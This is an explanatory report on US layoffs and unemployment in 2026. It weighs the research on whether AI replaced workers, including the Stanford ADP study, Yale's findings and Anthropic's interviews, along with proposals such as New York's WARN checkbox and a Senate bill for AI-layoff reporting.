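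The unemployment rate can also fall without anybody finding work. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November. In a labour force of 171 million with 7.05 million unemployed, which are round numbers close to the real ones, the unemployment rate is 4.1%. If 178,000 of the unemployed stop looking for work, they leave both totals, and the rate falls to 6.872 million divided by 170.822 million, or 4.0%, with as many people employed as before.

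Economists disagreed about whether this was good news. Carl Weinberg, who had seen no sign of recession in the January claims, called the November report "awesomely strong". He thought the economy was close to full employment and could not add many jobs because few idle people were left to hire. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck with little hiring and little firing.

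Wage growth fits Long's account better. Hourly pay had risen 3% in a year, down from 3.7% in the year to January, and prices had risen faster than pay. If employers were competing for scarce workers, pay growth should have been speeding up.

The fall in unemployment since January is also less impressive because it happened as a result of fewer people being in the labour force. The share of people aged 16 and over with a job was 59.3% in November, compared with about 59.4% in January, as estimated from that month's participation and unemployment rates. An ageing population and tighter immigration rules are likely reasons for the fall in participation.

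The unemployment rate can fall during a wave of layoffs if the people dismissed stop looking for work. JOLTS layoff figures and initial claims for unemployment benefits are more likely to show such a wave. Both were low, so the weak points of the 2026 labour market were in areas other than layoffs.

### The announcements that followed

Announced cuts fell by more than half from January to February. They then rose until May, but the third-quarter total of 129,591 was 26% below the long-run average for a third quarter.

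By the end of November, announced job cuts for the year totaled 692,510, which was 478,311 (41%) fewer than in the same months of 2025. The end of the federal cuts explains about 57% of the difference. Blumenfeld reported that government cuts had fallen 92% to 23,794, which implies a drop of roughly 274,000 from about 297,000 in the first 11 months of 2025.

That estimate includes state and local governments but leaves out contractors and non-profits that lost federal money. Counting the cuts under the two federal headings instead raises the share to at most about two-thirds.

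Employers outside government still announced about 23% fewer cuts than in the same months of 2025. Retailers announced some 70,000 fewer, about a third of that reduction. Only nine of the 30 industries announced more cuts than a year earlier.

Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October and the most for any November since 2022. Andy Challenger said the month "broke a run of quiet months" and blamed economic conditions and companies reorganising around automation and AI. The total was only 6% higher than in November 2025, but 59% above the average November since 2015.

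### What January's total did and did not predict

The January announcements were a good guide to what the companies that made them would do. UPS, for example, largely did what it had announced. Its employees, and people who worked in towns that depended on one of its buildings, were right to take the news seriously.

The total failed as a forecast for the country. Layoffs stayed at or below their December level in every month of bureau data cited here, unemployment claims fell to a 57-year low, and payrolls grew faster than in 2025.

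Chinn's forecast also failed, but one bad forecast does not refute the statistical link he found. Announcements were unusually low in the third quarter of 2026, and layoffs were also lower in September and October, as his test would suggest. Seasonally adjusted quarterly totals may well contain some information about layoffs, but a single January total contains much less, especially when two companies account for so much of it.

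The total was no better as a sign of the slow hiring that made it hard to find a new job in 2026.

It is too early to apply the same test to November's 75,321 cuts. The latest JOLTS estimate covers October, and Procter & Gamble has years left to carry out its plan.

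## Whether AI took over the work behind the cuts

US layoffs stayed low in 2026, but AI could still have taken over some of the work in the jobs that employers said in January they would cut. Employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people a month, so software could replace several thousand of them without noticeably changing the total. The reasons employers gave can't show whether this happened, but economists have better evidence from comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't.

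### What replacement would look like

Suppose a company's 100 customer-service staff answer 10,000 questions a week. If the company installs a chatbot that answers 3,000 of them and dismisses 30 people, the software has replaced those 30, because the company still answers 10,000 questions. Suppose instead that the company loses customers, receives only 7,000 questions a week and dismisses 30 people for that reason. If it is also trying out a chatbot, it could announce the cuts in the same words.

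If AI replaced workers, output should have held up while the jobs disappeared. Jobs should also have fallen most in AI-exposed occupations, where current AI systems can do or speed up many of the tasks, and at companies that use the technology. This pattern should remain after accounting for other causes. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have reduced office jobs without AI.

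Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) points out that companies may also change their hiring plans before they start using AI tools. Jobs may therefore fall before any software does the work.

Few studies can check a company's payroll, output and use of AI together. Economists can get payroll records fairly easily, but they rarely have data on the other two.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

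The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), a study of ADP payroll records by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They followed a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They ranked occupations by how much a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up their tasks, and divided the occupations into five groups.

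Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest.

Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The economists concluded that AI had not displaced workers across the economy.

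For the January job cuts, the most important finding is that the shortfall in young workers came from weaker hiring, which companies don't have to announce as a job cut. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers had become less likely to leave their employers since 2022, and that departures had fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

They also cite one contrary study, in which Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in California in occupations exposed to AI. Layoffs may therefore have played some part, at least in a state with many technology companies.

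The Stanford shortfall also grew too slowly to explain the January surge. It widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, about a third of a percentage point a month, while announced job cuts tripled between December and January.

#### Interest rates, overhiring and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. Among companies they could follow back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduced the gap only to 17.8 points. Some industries that suffer badly when rates rise, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap to 15.2 points. Leaving out technology companies reduced it only slightly, so overhiring in that industry can't be the whole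 explanation.

Education made a much bigger difference. When the economists adjusted for the share of workers with college degrees in each occupation, the gap halved to 9.1 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, the gap was 8.0 points, which could be due to chance.

It is hard to know which figure is better. AI is particularly good at using written knowledge, which is mostly what universities teach. An occupation's share of graduates may therefore be another measure of its exposure to AI. If so, adjusting for it removes part of the effect the economists were trying to measure. But if graduates were struggling for a separate reason, such as the pandemic's disruption of their education, the smaller, adjusted figure is better.

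Another objection is that the decline started too early for AI to be the cause, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that, for young workers, the relative position of exposed occupations rose about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and then fell about 30. By late 2022, the fall had erased the pandemic gain. If pandemic overhiring were the full explanation, the decline should have stopped around then, but it continued for more than three years.

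The most serious objection is that the companies in the sample may not represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey, where the margin of error included zero. The economists' summary of their paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Revisions to the survey's population weights explain part of it. Even so, the national effect could be several times smaller than 19%.

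The study also lacks two parts of the test for replacement, because it doesn't measure output and it compares occupations rather than companies that use AI with companies that don't. Its best evidence that AI is involved comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use it to help them do the work. The link with automation weakened steadily with workers' age, a pattern that interest rates or remote work would not obviously cause. Still, the economists describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

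Results from other researchers vary. Tucker (2026) found that hiring of early-career workers fell in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT appeared, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). That may be too soon for AI to be the cause, since few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks, and the lab notes that some of the decline may have begun earlier. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found that employment rose on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI could substitute for workers more directly, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

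AI's quickest effects were on freelancers, whose clients can switch to a chatbot without dismissing anyone. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These losses look more like replacement by AI than most of the January cuts do, but counts of announced job cuts don't include them.

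### Studies that found no overall effect

Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, looked for AI's effects in the mix of occupations across the whole workforce. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the occupations most at risk should be shrinking. They compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with earlier periods and found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*.

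The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but this began before companies used AI widely. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) also found no sign that exposure to AI was related to changes in employment or unemployment. The lab still held that view in mid-2026, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

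The Yale and Stanford results can both be true. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. A shortfall of about a fifth among those exposed young workers equals roughly 1% of all the jobs in the sample, which could easily go unnoticed in a study of the whole workforce. Data on whole occupations also don't show changes within them, such as when a company stops hiring junior programmers but keeps its senior ones.

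In March 2026 Anthropic published a study of unemployment, based on the government's monthly household survey. Its economists measured workers' exposure to AI using both what AI could do in principle and what people used Claude for at work. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose tasks hardly appeared in the Claude data, such as cooks and motorcycle mechanics. Unemployment had followed similar trends in the two groups since late 2022.

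The method could detect only a difference of about one percentage point or more. Unemployment in the exposed group was about 3%, so it could have risen by a quarter undetected. But the method would have detected mass replacement of office workers.

The same study gives some support to the Stanford finding on hiring. People aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, and older workers had no such decline. The result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic points out that the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or returned to education.

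Anthropic's figures also suggest that around the time of the January cuts, companies were far from automating everything they could, even in the occupations best suited to AI. A language model could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but people were using Claude for only 33%. Counting other companies' products would raise the 33%, and use has probably grown since.

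Companies could also respond to AI by holding down pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment firm Apollo. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations where people used AI heavily. They concluded that companies were keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

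Unlike Edlich and Slok, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of the adjustment was in employment and little was in base pay. The two studies cover different workers and measure exposure differently, so both could be partly right. Edlich and Slok's largest wage effect was a 24.3% decline for service workers, which is a reason for caution because one would not expect AI to affect low-paid service jobs most strongly. Neither study found large job losses across all ages.

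### What happened at companies that use AI

National data rarely show which employers use AI. For *Working with AI* (2026), researchers at Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring.

In Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions were at growing companies that thought AI would let them avoid creating extra jobs. In about a third of cases, the company did not replace people who resigned. Ten companies had hired more people because of AI, mostly to introduce the tools.

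One company planned to hire people to check documents against its approval rules. It cut the planned number of reviewers by more than 90% after giving the task to an AI agent, a program that works with little supervision. This is closer to replacement than anything employers announced in January, because software now does a specific task that the company had planned to hire people for. But the company had not yet hired those reviewers, so nobody lost a job.

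The interviews have weaknesses. Anthropic was asking its own customers about its own product, and managers may prefer to talk about hiring less than about dismissing people. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the researchers chose the companies for variety rather than to represent the economy. The two-thirds figure therefore can't be applied to US employers in general. Faisal also reports that contractors, especially those abroad, lost work first. The Challenger count would probably miss many of these losses, since a company can let a contract expire without announcing a job cut.

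Anthropic has also studied its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts as its staff used AI agents. Individual employees' output also rose over time, so the increase did not come only from hiring better people.

Entry-level staff fell from nearly 30% of technical hires at Anthropic to 9% after March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). The company attributed the change to AI. Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned its motives, since it was preparing for a possible stock-market listing and benefits if people believe AI can do this much. The entry-level share can also fall when a company hires as many juniors as before but more senior people.

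### What programmers' output implies for job cuts

Software companies are the most likely place to find AI replacing workers, because programmers use it so heavily. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

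The difference greatly affects how many programmers a company can dismiss. Suppose it has 100, and AI lets each of them write 180% more code. Judging by code alone, it could dismiss 64, because the other 36 would write as much as all 100 did before. But if each programmer contributes only 30% more to releases, those 36 would produce less than half as many releases as before (36 × 1.3 ≈ 47). To keep releases steady, the company would need about 77 programmers, so it could dismiss only 23.

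This calculation is rough because 180% was the largest increase in coding, releases vary in size, and it assumes that a team half the size releases half as much. Other steps in making software, such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it, still take people's time. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

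If reviewing code is the bottleneck, a company that dismisses experienced programmers may release less software, however much code its AI writes. It can more easily do without some of the beginners who used to write simple code, which fits the fall in junior hiring. Large cuts across a whole company are harder to justify this way. After its reduction of more than 40%, Block would need output per person to rise by much more than 30% to maintain its total output, though many of its employees were not programmers.

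### Better records of AI-related layoffs

Employers could settle many of these questions by recording which work AI has taken over. Elena Magrini, the Lightcast economist who saw no sign in the labour data that AI was replacing workers on a large scale, told *Human Resources Director* in October 2026 that workplace AI projects fail because companies start by asking what they can automate. She advised companies to start with a specific business problem, decide how to measure success and compare the results with the existing way of working. A company that did this before cutting jobs would know whether AI had taken over the work.

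In the same article, Andy Challenger suggested that companies could judge whether their AI tools were working by looking at productivity, errors, the quality of people's jobs and whether staff felt less connected to the company. He did not join Magrini in disputing that AI was replacing workers on a large scale, although the article presents them together.

His firm's count is consistent with her view. Employers attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI in the first seven months of 2026, or about 16,100 a month. Even if AI had immediately replaced all of those workers, they would equal about 1% of monthly layoffs and discharges.

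#### New York's question

In January 2025 New York Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information from companies that file WARN notices. Since March 2025 the form has had a checkbox for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those that tick it must name the technology, National Law Review reported.

More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in New York in roughly the first year that the form asked about technology, a period that included January 2026, and none reported AI-related layoffs. National Law Review suggests that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in the state or companies were not reporting it. Underreporting probably accounts for at least part of the result. The form asks only whether technology contributed, so a company should tick the box even if AI played a small part,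 but doing so may attract questions from reporters, unions and remaining staff, and the company gains nothing from it.

The form also misses small cuts, such as the 12 disputed nursing jobs at Montefiore, and no layoff form can record hires a company decides not to make.

#### The federal bill

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* on 5 November 2025. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs due to AI to the Labor Department every quarter, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. They would also have to report positions they left unfilled because of AI, and any hiring or retraining it led to. The department would publish the results.

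Including unfilled positions is a big improvement on the Challenger count and WARN notices, because most of the evidence for AI's effects concerns hiring. The bill would still rely on companies to decide which changes were due to AI. It might also miss the most common response in Anthropic's interviews, where companies grew without creating new jobs, because jobs that were never created wouldn't count as unfilled positions.

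The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day the senators introduced it. In June 2026 the legislation tracker wtfvote.us listed no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and the senators will then have to introduce it again.

Warner has also urged the Labor Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to collect and publish more data on how AI affects workers, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). A regular government survey of companies' AI use, output and staffing would be more useful than another list of the reasons companies give for layoffs, because economists could compare companies that use AI with similar ones that don't.

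### Which January cuts could reflect replacement

Among the largest January cuts, some at technology companies best fit the test for whether AI took over the work, and those at UPS fit it least. The table shows how the test applies to employers with known or likely figures.

| Employer | Cuts counted | Could AI do the work? | Did output hold up? | Replacement by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
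| UPS | 30,000 | Mostly not | No, parcel volume fell | Very unlikely |
| Amazon | 16,000 | Some of it | Yes | Possible for some jobs |
| Trinity Health | Probably 13,965, by mistake | Some of it | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Dow | 4,500 | Some of it | Doubtful, in an industry slump | Little evidence |
| Autodesk and Pinterest | Fewer than 1,800 | Much of it | Unknown | Possible for some jobs |
| Angi | About 350 | Probably much of it | Unknown | Most plausible |

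Drivers and package handlers do physical work that language models can't do. UPS was also delivering fewer parcels, so it needed fewer workers. Its automated buildings replaced some labour, but when people said AI was taking jobs in January, they didn't mean this kind of sorting machinery.

Amazon's cuts are the hardest to explain. It was cutting office jobs while its business grew, and it had plenty of AI tools, but it was also removing layers of management that it had added in the pandemic. From the outside, replacing people with AI and removing those layers would look much the same. Managers tend to be experienced, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no shortfall among experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI. AI may have made some of the 16,000 jobs unnecessary, but Amazon has published nothing that shows how many.

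Trinity's billing staff did the kind of rule-based office work that AI can often help with. Trinity outsourced that work to a vendor, whose employees may now do it, with or without AI. Most of the job cuts counted at Trinity probably never happened.

Dow expected only a quarter of its programme's financial gain in 2026, so AI and automation had probably not taken over the work of 4,500 people by the end of January. The cuts are better described as a bet on future productivity, and Dow also needed to save money.

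Autodesk and Pinterest employ many people in occupations exposed to AI, but both described their cuts as a way to move money towards AI. Angi gave efficiency from AI as its main reason, and answering customers' questions is among the tasks that companies most often automate. Angi's cuts are the most likely to reflect work taken over by AI, but the company did not publish the before-and-after figures that Magrini recommends.

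UPS and the entry that appears to be Trinity's make up about 44,000 of the January cuts, or 41%, and AI probably replaced workers in almost none of them. Amazon's cuts and everything that Challenger's firm listed under AI come to 23,624, or 22%. That is a generous upper limit on how many of the cuts with some visible connection to AI or AI-exposed work came from AI replacing workers, and the true number is probably far lower. The other 41,000 or so were spread across employers that mostly gave no details of the jobs involved.
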